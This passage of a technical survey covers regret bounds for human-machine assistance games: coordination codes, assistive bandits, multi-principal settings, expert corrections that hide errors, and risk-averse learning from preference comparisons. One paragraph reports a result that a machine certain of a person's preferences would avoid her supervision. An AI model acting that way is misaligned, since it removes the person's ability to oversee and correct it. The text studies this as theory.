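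### Where the 3/4 power comes from

Suppose the plan changes S times at regular intervals. Each stretch lasts T/S rounds, and the machine loses about √(T/S) while it learns the new policy. Its total loss is about S · √(T/S) = √(T · S). With √T changes, this becomes √(T · √T) = T^(3/4).

Over 10,000 rounds, for example, there are 100 stretches of 100 rounds each. The machine loses about 10 in each stretch, or 1,000 in total, while the planner's own regret is only about 100. Including the numbers of actions, the full bound is of order

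n_H^(5/4) · n_M^(3/4) · T^(3/4) · log(n_M · T) + n_H · n_M · √T.

The same ingredients seem to allow a better rate, though the paper does not make this calculation. If the stable planner is limited to S switches, for any S, its regret is about √T + T/S, again ignoring logarithms and the numbers of actions. Adding the machine's √(T · S) gives a total that grows like T^(3/4) when S is √T, but only like T^(2/3) when S is T^(1/3). At 100 million rounds, with all constants set to 1, the total falls from about 1.02 million to about 440,000, because the machine has fewer changes to follow and this outweighs the increase in the planner's regret.

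Players can coordinate with less regret when nothing is hidden. In *Decentralized Cooperative Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Information Structure* (2021), a leader moves first, a follower sees the move and responds, and both want the same reward. If the leader has A actions and the follower has B, regret is about √(A · B · T), up to logarithmic factors, and the players need no code. The best response to each of the leader's moves stays the same, so the follower has to learn it only once. In the hospital, however, the best response to the red button depends on what the patient currently means by it.

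### Agreeing on a code beforehand

The pair can reduce the regret that coordination adds to about √T if the human can tell the machine about each new plan. Before the first round, they agree on a code that represents every machine policy as a sequence of human actions. They also share a random string of human actions that signals that a message follows.

Whenever the plan changes, the human first plays the announcement, which takes about 2 · log T / log n_H rounds. She then spells out the machine's new policy, which takes about n_H · log n_M / log n_H rounds. With ten actions on each side and T = 10,000, the announcement takes eight rounds and the policy takes ten. The pair may earn no reward in those 18 rounds, but afterwards the machine follows the new policy exactly. The reward lost to coordination is now proportional to the number of switches, so about √T switches lose about √T reward.

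The machine is unlikely to mistake ordinary behaviour for an announcement. In the example, any given eight consecutive actions match the string with probability 10^(−8), so the chance of such a mistake over the whole game is at most 1 in 10,000. This argument relies on the sequence of preferences being fixed before the players draw the string.

In this version, the machine does not use the rewards it observes, so the agreed code could also replace the assumption that it sees them. The paper does not discuss this.

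The table compares the bounds, leaving out constants. The last column shows roughly how many rounds pass before each bound falls below T, and so becomes informative, when each side has ten actions.

| Arrangement | Bound at γ = 1 − 1/e | Informative after |
|---|---|---|
| One planner controls both | n_H · √(T · log n_M) | 230 rounds |
| Two learners with an agreed code | n_H · n_M · √T + n_H^(3/2) · n_M^(1/2) · √T · log(n_M · T) · log T | 3 billion rounds |
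| Two learners without a code | n_H · n_M · √T + n_H^(5/4) · n_M^(3/4) · T^(3/4) · log(n_M · T) | 10^14 rounds |

Most of the difficulty therefore comes from coordination, at least in the bounds. The algorithms themselves may do much better.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe the √T rate as optimal up to logarithmic factors, but their lower bound applies only at γ = 1. Its hard case resembles the one for bandits. The human has a single action, and the machine has to guess which of two preferences she has, one of which is more common by only about 1/√T. Any way of guessing earns about 1/2 per round, which is more than 63% of the benchmark (about 0.32). Regret at γ = 0.63 is therefore negative, so the example does not show that the theorem's rate is the best possible.

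They leave open whether a pair can achieve √T regret without a code and how regret must depend on the numbers of actions. They also suggest extending the model to long interactions in which the preference stays fixed, and to machines with private information of their own.

### Preferences that react to past play

The bounds do not hold if an adversary can choose each preference after seeing how the pair has played. In the earlier signalling game, such an adversary made regret at least T/6 when γ = 1.

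The proof relies on the two players randomising independently. If they communicate a preference correctly more than half the time, the machine must interpret some signal as that preference more than half the time. Each signal can have only one such interpretation, so two signals let the players communicate at most two of the three preferences this reliably. The adversary picks the third, so the pair earns at most 1/2 per round, compared with at least 2/3 for the best fixed pair.

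With n_H signals and at least one more preference than signals, the lower bound is (n_H − 1)/(2n_H + 2) · T. This is about 0.41T for ten signals, and it approaches T/2 as the number of signals grows.

Like the √T lower bound, this one is for γ = 1. With two or three signals, 63% of the benchmark is below 1/2, so the example does not rule out sublinear regret at γ = 0.63. With four signals, the benchmark is at least 0.8, and 63% of that is just above 1/2. Regret is therefore linear at γ = 0.63 too when there are four or more signals.

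Altschuler and Talwar describe a similar problem for any learner that can switch actions only S times. If an adversary assigns a loss of 1 whenever the learner repeats its last action, a learner with two actions has a regret of at least (T − 1)/2 − S over T rounds. With 100 switches in 10,000 rounds, this lower bound is about 4,900. The planner that the human simulates also has to switch rarely, so it would have the same problem.

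Real preferences often depend on what has happened before. A patient who has just had soup may not want it again, which violates the assumption of a fixed sequence. Regret need not be linear in this case, because she is not trying to defeat the robot, but the theorems don't cover it.

### A benchmark that ignores risk

The algorithms maximise total reward and rely on sums of submodular functions being submodular. CVaR does not preserve submodularity. Suppose the patient judges the robot by the worst third of her requests. With only the morning tray or only the evening tray available, three of the six items are missing, so the worst third of requests all fail and the CVaR at level 1/3 is 0. With both trays available, it is 1. The evening tray therefore adds nothing to an empty plan but adds 1 to a plan that already includes the morning tray, which violates the diminishing returns that submodularity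 requires.

Soma and Yoshida (2021), in *Online Risk-Averse Submodular Maximization*, cite a 2015 proof by Takanori Maehara that no efficient algorithm can always find a single set whose CVaR is at least some fixed fraction of the best possible. Zhou and Tokekar (2018), in *An Approximation Algorithm for Risk-averse Submodular Optimization*, note that the result depends on standard assumptions in complexity theory.

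Soma and Yoshida recover the factor 1 − 1/e by choosing a random mix of sets instead of one set. They average the reward over the mix in each scenario and then take the CVaR across scenarios. In the hospital, a robot that tosses a coin between the morning and evening trays would score 0.5 for every item, so its CVaR would be 0.5. That may suit someone who cares about her average over many days, but a patient who needs a particular item today might not get it. The gap to the guaranteed level also shrinks slowly, like T^(−1/10) after T samples. With a constant of 1, it takes 10 billion samples to reduce the gap to 0.1.

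Zhou and Tokekar choose only one set, because some decisions happen only once. Their guarantee is reduced by an error term that grows as α falls. When returns diminish as strongly as possible, the guarantee gives no useful bound for any α up to 1/2.

An assistance game could include risk within a single round by letting the reward be the human's risk-adjusted value of an uncertain outcome. The machine would then have to observe how she valued the gamble, not just how it turned out. For example, the machine could not tell from one trip that took 20 minutes what she thought of the risk that it would take an hour.

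The stable planner also adds a risk because it draws its random numbers only once. Suppose it kept the half-and-half plan for the whole game, and the patient always wanted coffee. There is a 1/4 chance that both buttons would bring the evening tray, so she would never get coffee. With new random numbers each day, she would get coffee about three days in four. Expected reward is the same in both cases, so expected regret does not measure this risk.

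### What the human has to do

The most obvious objection to these theorems is that the human has to run an algorithm. She would need to remember every past preference, update weights on all n_H · n_M pairs of actions, and keep using random numbers drawn before the first round. She would also have to follow the plan while the machine was visibly misinterpreting her actions. If a patient pressed the red button for coffee and kept getting the evening tray, she would have to go on pressing it until the robot learned. Most people would try the green button instead, which would change the code while the robot was learning it.

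Software could run the algorithm for her, but she would have to tell it her preference in every round. If she can do that, she could tell the machine instead.

The theorem places fewer restrictions on the machine, which can use any algorithm with the best possible rate of tracking regret. The paper's abstract describes the result as holding for any no-regret algorithm, but low external regret is not enough in general, because a learner can have it and still adapt slowly when the plan changes.

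The decomposition also suggests that a simpler human could be easier to help. If she never changes what her buttons mean, the plan never switches, and the machine's regret from learning her code grows only as √T. The pair's performance then depends on how good her code is.

*AssistanceZero* trains a machine to work with a fixed model of how people behave, so the human doesn't have to follow a prescribed algorithm. The task is to build houses in the video game Minecraft. Only the human sees the blueprint, and each correct block earns 1 while each incorrect one loses 1. A neural network predicts the blueprint and the human's next moves, and the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions. The goal stays the same throughout a house, and the assistant learns in simulation beforehand. Unlike the machine in the repeated game, it has to help without seeing the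 rewards.

The method has no regret bound, but it works on a far larger problem than any for which the bounds above are informative. In simulation, the method's assistant built about 26% of each house and cut the human model's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that learned by imitating an expert helper built about 3%. In a study with 16 people, participants rated the helpfulness of the method's assistant at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the method's assistant than when they built alone.

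The choice of human model mattered a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues, who developed the method, tried eight models, two of which learned only to maximise reward. Those two were the worst at predicting real people's actions, and they finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people. Assistants trained with them also performed worst across the full set of human models. The best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of recorded human play. This is evidence against assuming that people behave like an optimising algorithm, although it comes from one game and recordings of only five people.

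## What the bounds assume about the human

The bounds for the repeated game hold only if the human follows a prescribed algorithm. Other models let her act more naturally, but each still assumes something about what she knows, how she responds or what she wants. When such an assumption fails, regret can grow in proportion to T instead of staying constant. However, some of her apparent weaknesses make her easier to help.

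### She knows what she wants

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a machine that helps a person who does not yet know what she likes, such as a newcomer to a city choosing a café. In each round she suggests an action to the machine, the machine takes that action or a different one, and only she sees the reward.

They begin with a human who does know her preferences but makes mistakes. Her suggestions are independent from round to round. She suggests the best action with probability f\* and each worse action i with some smaller probability f_i. The machine simply takes the action she has suggested most often so far. However long the game lasts, its expected regret is at most

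Σ (μ\* − μ_i) / (√f\* − √f_i)²,

where the sum is over the worse actions, and μ\* and μ_i are the average rewards of the best action and of action i.

Regret stays finite because the human's mistakes average out. If she suggests the best action with frequency f\* and a worse action i with frequency f_i, the probability that she has suggested i more often after t rounds is at most exp(−t(√f\* − √f_i)²), and these probabilities have a finite sum over all rounds. With two actions, if the wrong one loses 1, regret is at most 2.5 when she is right 90% of the time, about 50 when she is right 60% of the time, and about 5,000 when she is right 51% of the time. Acting alone with a 10% error rate, she would lose about 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. In an ordinary bandit, regret grows like log T because the machine has to keep testing actions that look worse. Here it doesn't have to, because her suggestions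 keep coming whatever it does.

The same rule can fail if she is still learning. Suppose her usual café is always worth 0.5 to her, while a new one is worth 1 on 70% of visits and 0 on the rest. She tries the new café first and then always suggests the one with the better average so far. With probability 0.3, the first visit is worth 0 and she suggests the usual café next. Each café then has one suggestion. If the machine breaks the tie in favour of her latest suggestion, they never try the new café again and lose an average of 0.2 per round. Expected regret thus grows by at least 0.06 per round. Chan and colleagues prove that a greedy learner and a machine that follows her most frequent suggestion can get stuck on the worse option in this way.

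To prevent this, the machine can book every café occasionally, at a decreasing rate, and otherwise follow her most frequent suggestion. Average regret then goes to zero, provided she suggests the café with the best record more often than any other. The machine still sees no rewards, but the extra visits let her correct mistaken impressions.

### A bad learner can be a good partner

Under a rule called win-stay-lose-shift, the human suggests the last action again if it earned 1 and switches to another at random if it earned 0. Suppose one café is good on 80% of visits and another on 40%. On her own, she would leave the better café after 20% of visits and the worse one after 60%. In the long run, she would spend a quarter of her time at the worse café and lose an average of 0.1 per round indefinitely.

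If the machine knows her rule, regret can grow as slowly as log T. She suggests returning to a café after a good visit and switching to the other after a bad one. She does badly alone because she overreacts to a single visit, but this reaction lets the machine work out every reward and run any bandit algorithm.

Chan and colleagues also give a lower limit on how much information the human must reveal. If N actions are equally likely to be best and the machine picks a wrong one with probability at most e, her suggestions must have carried at least (1 − e) · log₂ N − 1 bits of information about which action is best. For 16 actions and a 10% error rate, that is 2.6 bits.

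In simulations, a neural network learned to help several kinds of artificial human choose among four actions over 50 rounds. The table shows how much its help changed total reward. The last column gives the results when the network had trained with a human who knows the best action but occasionally chooses another by mistake.

| Human's strategy | Machine expects this strategy | Machine expects someone who knows the best action |
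|---|---|---|
| Best record so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Optimistic choices with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index, a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Win-stay-lose-shift had a regret of 3.5 with help, compared with 3.2 for the best strategy without help. Across strategies, regret with help was lower when the human's first five suggestions revealed more about the best action (correlation −0.82).

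A machine that expected the wrong kind of learner could also do harm. The human in the first row benefited only when the machine had trained with exactly her strategy. Win-stay-lose-shift was less useful when the human's own choices took effect, because she could no longer report a bad visit without going somewhere else. All these humans were simple programs, so the results show that the machine's model of the human matters, but they don't show which model fits real people.

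Copying a learner is much easier than working out her preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) proves that a machine that repeats her previous action has regret of at most 1 plus her own. But if the machine knows only that her regret is sublinear, no algorithm can guarantee good estimates of how much she values each action, and the total error can grow linearly with T. For example, someone who settles on tea does not reveal whether she finds coffee nearly as good or much worse, which matters when tea is unavailable.

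Some randomness in her choices solves this problem. Suppose she eventually chooses each drink with probability proportional to exp(β × reward). If she orders tea three times as often as coffee, tea is worth log(3)/β more to her. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a machine can estimate her rewards from such frequencies as she learns, if it knows β and the sum of the rewards.

A machine that gives advice may also have to choose between making the best use of what the human currently knows and giving her opportunities to learn, which may improve decisions only in the long run. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) models this choice.

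### She responds optimally

Zhao and colleagues show that even when a human knows the task perfectly, how well she teaches the machine depends on what her responses reveal. In their shared-reward game, they assume that she answers the machine's move with the action that has the highest average reward. A risk-averse human could violate this assumption without making any mistakes.

In the favourable case, the machine and the human each pick a direction in d-dimensional space, a_M and a_H, and the reward is θ · a_M + θ · a_H, where θ is the right direction. Each term is 1 when the direction is right and falls as the angle from θ grows. The human's best response is always θ, so the machine can copy the average of her past responses. If it sees each response with random error, its estimate is off by about √(d/t) after t rounds.

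The reward the machine loses in round t is proportional to the square of that error, or about d/t. A direction that is 10 degrees off loses 1.5% of the machine's part of the reward, and one that is 5 degrees off loses 0.4%. The sum of 1/t over T rounds is about log T. The full bound is of order log T · (d + log T), which grows like log² T when d is fixed. A machine that saw only the rewards would have regret of about √T. With all constants set to 1, log² T is 191 after a million rounds and √T is 1,000.

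### When her corrections hide the machine's errors

Zhao and colleagues call the unfavourable case the "curse of expertise". The machine again picks a direction, now in d − 1 dimensions. The human picks a number b between 0 and 1 for how far she takes over. The reward is

(1 − b) · (θ · a_M) + b · (1 − Δ).

If the human takes over completely, the reward is 1 − Δ whatever the machine did. If she leaves the machine alone, the reward is θ · a_M. She chooses whichever earns more, so the reward is max{1 − Δ, θ · a_M}.

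Suppose Δ is 0.1. Every direction more than about 26 degrees from θ then earns exactly 0.9, even the opposite direction, which would have earned −1 without her correction. Her response is no more informative than the reward, because she takes over completely in all of these cases. Until the machine happens to choose a direction in the narrow cone around θ, it cannot tell which way to turn and loses 0.1 in every round.

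A random direction is less likely to fall inside the cone as the number of dimensions grows. The chance is 14% in two dimensions, 5% in three, about 1 in 12,500 in ten, and about 1 in 70 million in twenty.

A rough count of cones gives the growth rate of regret. The number of separate cones that the machine may have to search is about Δ^(−(d−2)/2). In the hardest case, searching them takes all T rounds, which happens when Δ is about T^(−2/(d−2)). The machine then loses Δ in each round, for a total of about

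T^((d−4)/(d−2)).

Zhao and colleagues prove this lower bound for d of at least 4. The exponent is 0.5 for d = 6, 0.75 for d = 10 and 0.98 for d = 100. They also give an algorithm that ignores the human's responses and has regret of about T^((d+1)/(d+2)) for any reward that is linear in d features.

If she handed over control of b, the machine would face an ordinary linear bandit, with regret of about d√T. So she makes learning harder by doing the best she can in each round. A more patient expert might let some harmless mistakes happen, just as the paperclip maker gave up a little value to teach her preference. Zhao and colleagues leave open how such an expert should behave. In other cases, her responses narrow the search without revealing the best action. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which watching her reduces regret from at least T^((d−4)/(d−2)) to about √T.

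### Finding her optimum without learning her objective

If the human responds optimally, a machine can also skip inferring what she wants. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) tested a method that uses only her actions. The machine first holds its action fixed and records her response. It then changes its action whenever she changes hers, and observes how she uses this control.

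Suppose the human's cost is ½h² + ½m², where h is her action and m is the machine's. The machine does not know this formula. It first holds m at 0.6, and she chooses h = 0, for a cost of 0.18. Next, it sets m to 0.6 + h. She then chooses h = −0.3, which brings m to 0.3 and lowers the cost to 0.09. The machine repeats the process from 0.3, and each round halves its distance from the optimum, m = 0, where she would have no reason to move it.

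Isa and colleagues recruited 140 people online and asked them to keep a circle on a screen as small as possible by moving a mouse. The size of the circle showed the cost. Over ten repetitions, the machine's estimates consistently converged towards the minimum, in versions where each player controlled one or two numbers.

The paper has no regret bound and leaves general conditions for convergence and its speed to future work. In the example above, the excess cost would fall by three-quarters with each repetition, so the total would never exceed 0.36. But if her responses always contained some random error, the machine's estimate would keep fluctuating, and regret would grow linearly unless the machine took smaller and smaller steps. The experimenters also chose the cost function, so the study did not test whether people with their own goals respond as precisely.

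### She is one person with one objective

A household robot or a recommendation system may have to serve many people at once. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), a machine aims to maximise the average reward across a group. In each round it either acts itself or lets one person act. Each person knows her own rewards, and the machine sees what people choose but not what they receive. If there is only one person and she always picks her favourite action, the machine can copy her and have no regret. The paper proves that with several people who all choose perfectly, regret grows linearly for some groups if the machine watches for a while before settling on one action.

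An example with two groups of three people shows why.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, action A | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Group 1, action B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1 | **0.66** |
| Group 2, action A | 1 | 1 | 0.49 | **0.83** |
| Group 2, action B | 0 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

In both groups, the first two people always choose A and the third always chooses B, so the machine can't tell the groups apart, however long it observes them. Always taking A loses 0.32 per round in group 1, and always taking B loses 0.66 per round in group 2. Even the best random mixture of A and B loses about 0.22 per round in at least one group.

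If people mistakenly chose their less preferred action more often when the difference in value was small, the machine could estimate the strength of each person's preference from her choices. But it would need many choices from each person. Users who help train a language model by comparing two answers may each make only one comparison, and the developers may not know who made it.

Suppose 70% of users prefer answer x by 0.3 and 30% prefer answer y by 1. On average, y is better by 0.09. But if each user's choices follow the exponential rule above with β = 10, x wins about two-thirds of the comparisons. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the learned policy's, and prove a lower bound on its worst-case value. A ratio above 1 means linear regret at γ = 1, since the machine loses the same fraction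 of the benchmark in every round. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies whether the best guarantee for the whole population can also hold within each of several overlapping groups.

People in a group may also have a reason to mislead the machine. Someone whose favourite option has no chance of winning might pretend to prefer her second choice. Fickinger and colleagues use a theorem about voting to show that this is hard to rule out if demonstrations matter little compared with what the machine does later. Any deterministic rule that gives each person a best strategy whatever the others do must either let one person decide or allow only two outcomes.

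People have less reason to give false demonstrations if they receive the rewards of the actions they demonstrate. Suppose a person's favourite action is worth 0.6 to her and her second choice 0.5, and the machine will act once after the demonstrations. Each false demonstration loses her at least 0.1, and influencing the machine can gain her at most 0.6, so giving more than six can never leave her better off. In a sequel with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that people's actions reveal their preferences if they earn a large enough share of the total reward through those actions.

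### Unknown people with interests of their own

The groups above share a machine that helps them. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) studies a more general leader-follower game without a shared objective. In each round, the leader commits to a strategy, and a follower drawn at random from an unknown population responds in her own interest. The leader does not know what any type of follower wants.

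Watching the followers' actions is provably not enough to guarantee sublinear regret in every game. If each of the followers' payoffs takes L bits to write down, then for any algorithm there is a game in which regret is still proportional to the number of rounds after about 2^(2L) rounds. With L = 32, that is about 1.8 × 10^19 rounds, or more than 500,000 years at a million rounds per second. The theorem rules out any guarantee of sublinear regret that holds regardless of L, though it leaves open the possibility of learning after that point for a fixed L.

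In the proof, every follower takes the one action that benefits the leader when the leader's strategy falls in a small region unknown to the leader. All strategies outside that region give the leader the same feedback, so it may have to search an exponential number of regions, much like the machine searching for Zhao and colleagues' cone. If the leader learned each follower's type after that follower acted, regret could be about √T, ignoring its dependence on the size of the game.

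This result does not carry over directly to assistance games. The followers in the hard case withhold the useful action because it does not benefit them. In an assistance game, any action that advances the machine's objective benefits the human equally, so she would take it whenever it was the best available response. In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' model, the machine also sees the reward after each round. Still, Zhao and colleagues' lower bound shows that a shared objective does not by itself make learning fast.

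### She can convey what she knows

In many real systems, the machine gives advice and the human decides. For example, a program may warn a doctor that a patient is at risk of cardiac arrest, and the doctor then chooses a treatment. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2020) studies how well such a pair can learn to work together. In the paper's model, the human and the machine want the same outcome, and both see the final action and its reward.

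Private information and opacity can both get in the way. Private information means that one player knows something the other doesn't, such as what the patient said in the consultation. Opacity means that neither player knows which decision rules the other is considering, so the machine can't tell what the doctor would have done if it had given different advice.

Suppose the machine chooses among N₁ programs for turning data into advice, and the doctor decides how to use that advice when choosing a treatment. If nothing is hidden, one round can provide evidence about many programs. When an operation goes well, every program that would have led the doctor to operate gets credit. With private information or opacity, the machine may not know which programs those are, so it learns only about the one it used. Its worst-case regret over T rounds is then at least of order √(T · N₁), even if the doctor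 never changes how she uses the advice.

The table gives the bounds for a million rounds, two treatments, two possible pieces of advice, and a thousand rules on each side. The constant in the lower bound is set to 1.

| Situation | Bound | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | At most √(2TK · ln(N₁N₂)) | 7,400 |
| Private information or opacity | At least about √(T · N₁) | 32,000 |
| Same, but the doctor chooses the program | At most √(2TKN₁ · ln(N₁N₂)) | 235,000 |
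| Independent rules | At most √(8TK · ln max{N₁, N₂}) | 10,500 |

In the third row, the doctor tells the machine which program to run in each round, so only she has to keep track of how well the combinations work. In the last row, the ranking of the programs does not depend on how the doctor uses the advice, and the ranking of her ways of using it does not depend on the program, so the two can learn separately. This holds, for instance, if a fixed rule assigns each case to the doctor or the machine, or if the doctor never changes her behaviour and the machine only learns when to defer to her.

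With five candidate programs instead of a thousand, the lower bound in the second row falls to about 2,200. Bordt and von Luxburg note that developers often prepare a few programs from past data and test which works best with doctors. The repeated-game bounds require the human to work out what every pair of actions would have earned, which neither player could do under opacity.

### She takes good advice

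Advice that would be perfect for a machine acting alone can leave a person worse off than no advice. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) gives an example. A user who turns left earns 0.5. If she turns right, she chooses again, and this time left loses 1 and right earns 1. On her own, she turns left at the start.

The best plan is to turn right twice. Suppose the assistant recommends this, and she follows each suggestion with probability p. When she ignores the first suggestion she turns left as usual, and when she ignores the second she picks at random. Her average reward is

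p² + (1 − p)/2.

This is below 0.5 whenever p is between 0 and 1/2. At p = 1/4 it is 0.4375, so over 10,000 such tasks the advice would leave her 625 worse off than no help. This happens because the assistant leads her to a place where she needs its help, but she often ignores its advice there. An assistant that knew p would recommend the first left turn when p is below 1/2 and the two right turns when it is above.

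Dieckow and Murena prove that advice designed for a particular user never leaves her worse off than she would be alone, if the assistant knows how she behaves and how often she accepts suggestions. In simulations on a grid, overestimating how often she would accept did the most damage. For acceptance rates up to 30%, an assistant that had to learn these things along the way did about as well as one that knew them from the start. Dieckow and Murena do not establish how large the regret of ordinary task-optimal advice can be.

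People may also reject a good proposal because they can't check it, as when a programmer turns down a large rewrite of her code. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models the chance of acceptance as rising with a proposal's value and falling with its distance from what the person already has. A rejection can therefore mean that the person dislikes the proposal or finds it too hard to evaluate. A machine that always assumes dislike may learn the wrong preferences.

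Proposals that the human will probably reject can be the most useful for learning how much difficulty she can handle. In one example, a proposal at distance t improves the result by t, but the difficulty of evaluating it subtracts 0.5t². She is equally likely to accept or reject at t = 2, but the most informative proposal is at about t = 3, where she accepts only 17% of the time. Proposals reveal little if they are small enough to check easily or so large that she is certain to reject them. In simulations, a planner that accounted for evaluation difficulty did better than one that ignored it, when that difficulty was the main obstacle.

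### Her preferences settle every choice

Calculating regret requires a single number for how good each outcome is. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a person may have several criteria and no fixed way to trade them off. Suppose a traveller rates a train at 4 for comfort and 9 for its effect on the climate, and a flight at 8 and 3. If comfort has weight w and climate has weight 1 − w, the train scores 9 − 5w and the flight 3 + 5w. The train scores higher when w is below 0.6, and the flight when it is above.

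If she has to choose, she may settle on a weight for that occasion. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8. She then picks the flight half the time, and a machine that assumes a single utility function will conclude that she finds the options about equally good and chooses with some noise. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this makes a rational person look irrational, so a machine certain of her preferences would avoid her supervision, as in their result for people who make mistakes. If she is rational and can instead answer that the options are incomparable, deferring to her is never worse on every criterion than acting without her.

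The machine in this example can't compute its regret from booking the train, because the regret depends on the weight w and the human has no single true weight. At w = 0.5 the train is the better choice and the regret is zero, while at w = 0.8 the regret is 2.

One substitute is Pareto regret, which Guan and Xu (2026) analyse for bandits in *Are Stochastic Multi-objective Bandits Harder than Single-objective Bandits?* An option's Pareto regret is the smallest amount that, if added to its score on every criterion, would leave no other option better on one criterion and at least as good on the rest. Suppose a coach scores 6 on both criteria and a bus scores 5 on both. The bus has a Pareto regret of 1, because adding 1 to both its scores would bring it level with the coach. The train, the flight and the coach all have a Pareto regret of zero, so the measure doesn't help to choose among them.

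Any option that is best on a single criterion has zero Pareto regret, however bad it is on the others. Guan and Xu's algorithm uses this by looking for the criterion with the clearest winner and then choosing that winner repeatedly. Its Pareto regret grows only like log T. With two criteria, if the best option leads by 0.001 on one and by 1 on the other, the bound depends only on the lead of 1. An option can even have zero Pareto regret when another is plainly better. An option that scores 1 and 0 has none when a rival scores 1 and 1, because any addition to its scores, however small, would put it ahead on the first criterion.

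A machine could instead treat the weight as a hidden type and minimise the largest regret over all plausible weights. For weights between 0.4 and 0.8, the largest regret is 2 for the train, 2 for the flight and 1 for the coach, so the machine would book the coach. Learning reduces this regret for an ordinary hidden type, but here there would be no true weight to find, so the largest regret would remain 1 on every trip, however many trips the machine observed.

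## How a known aversion to risk raises the regret of learning preferences

Most of the bounds so far apply to a human who cares only about average reward. Several theorems also bound the regret of a machine that learns the preferences of someone who dislikes risk, if the machine knows her risk level α from the start. These bounds rise as α falls, because her bad outcomes count for more and the machine sees few of them. How steeply they rise depends on whether she judges risk over a whole episode or at every step, and on whether anyone has tampered with her answers.

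### Learning from comparisons

In this line of work the machine does not see numerical rewards. It acts for an episode of H steps, such as one taxi ride, and records the trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions. The human then says which of two trajectories she prefers. If their total rewards are r₁ and r₂, she prefers the first with probability

σ(r₁ − r₂).

The function σ, called the link function, increases with the difference in reward, equals one half when the rewards are equal, and satisfies σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1, so the order in which she sees the trajectories doesn't matter. The usual choice is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which gives the Bradley–Terry model. If every ten minutes of travel lowers the reward by one unit, a passenger prefers a 20-minute ride to a 30-minute one 73% of the time, and to a 60-minute one 98% of the time.

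The bounds require the link function to have a slope of at least κ over all the differences that can occur. Where the function is nearly flat, her answers show which ride is better but reveal little about how much better it is. For example, differences of 4 and 5 give probabilities of 98.2% and 99.3% that she chooses the better ride. The logistic function has a slope of 0.25 at a difference of 0, about 0.2 at 1, and 0.000045 at 10. The bounds contain 1/κ or its square root, so they become weak when rides can differ greatly in value.

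The machine has to know σ, because the noise in her answers sets the scale of the rewards. The machine cannot detect a constant added to the reward of every trajectory from comparisons, but it doesn't need to, because such a constant raises the CVaR of every plan equally. T is the number of episodes, and the regret of an episode is the CVaR of the best plan minus the CVaR of the machine's plan.

### Risk over the whole episode or at every step

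Static CVaR applies once, to the total reward of the episode. Iterated CVaR applies again at every step. Working backwards from the end, it sets the value of a state s to

V_h(s) = r_h(s, a) + CVaR(V_(h+1)(s′)),

where r_h is the reward at step h, a is the planned action and s′ is the uncertain next state.

Suppose a journey has ten legs, each of which independently takes 10 or 20 minutes with equal probability. At α = 0.5, static CVaR is the average time of the slower half of all journeys, about 162 minutes. Iterated CVaR averages the slower half of outcomes for each leg, which is 20 minutes, so the total is 200 minutes, a time reached by only one journey in 1,024.

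Iterated CVaR may suit someone who wants protection at every stage, and a machine can plan backwards with it. However, α is no longer the fraction of journeys she is worried about. With static CVaR, α is that fraction, but the planner has to keep track of the total so far.

### Why iterated CVaR makes long episodes hard

*Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) proves the first regret bound for a risk-averse objective learned from comparisons. The machine knows neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities. It follows an arbitrary plan for one episode and keeps the resulting trajectory as a reference for every later episode.

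1. It finds the reward functions and transition rules that are consistent with the data so far.
2. It picks the combination that promises the highest iterated CVaR and follows the best plan for that combination.
3. It asks the human to compare the new trajectory with the reference.

The optimism in step 2 leads the machine to try plans that might be good. If a plan disappoints, the new data count against the combination that recommended it. Leaving out logarithms, regret is at most of order

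√(T · H³ · α^(−(H+1))) · (√(H · D_P) + √(D_R/κ)),

where D_P and D_R measure how varied the possible transition rules and reward functions are. The table shows the part of the bound that depends on α, which is √(α^(−(H+1))).

| Steps per episode | α = 0.5 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 11 | 89 |
| 5 | 8 | 125 | 8,000 |
| 10 | 45 | 7,000 | 14 million |

With rewards of at most 1 per step, regret over T five-step episodes cannot exceed 5T. At α = 0.05, the bound is higher than 5T for the first 320 million episodes, even if the expression in the second pair of brackets is only 1.

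A rough calculation shows where the power of α comes from. In a five-step episode at α = 0.05, the iterated score can depend entirely on a state that the machine reaches only when all four transitions have outcomes in the worst twentieth, which happens once in 160,000 episodes. In general, the machine visits such a state about T · α^(H−1) times in T episodes, so it can tell two actions there apart only if their rewards differ by more than about 1/√(T · α^(H−1)). If it loses that much in every episode, its regret is about √(T · α^(−(H−1))).

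Chen, Du and colleagues prove a lower bound at this rate, multiplied by the number of features that describe the transitions. The inverse power of α is therefore unavoidable, although the upper bound is larger by a factor of 1/α. The lower bound is for a machine that already knows the rewards, so it shows that learning the transitions can be this hard, but not that learning the human's preferences can be.

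### Does a fixed reference cause linear regret?

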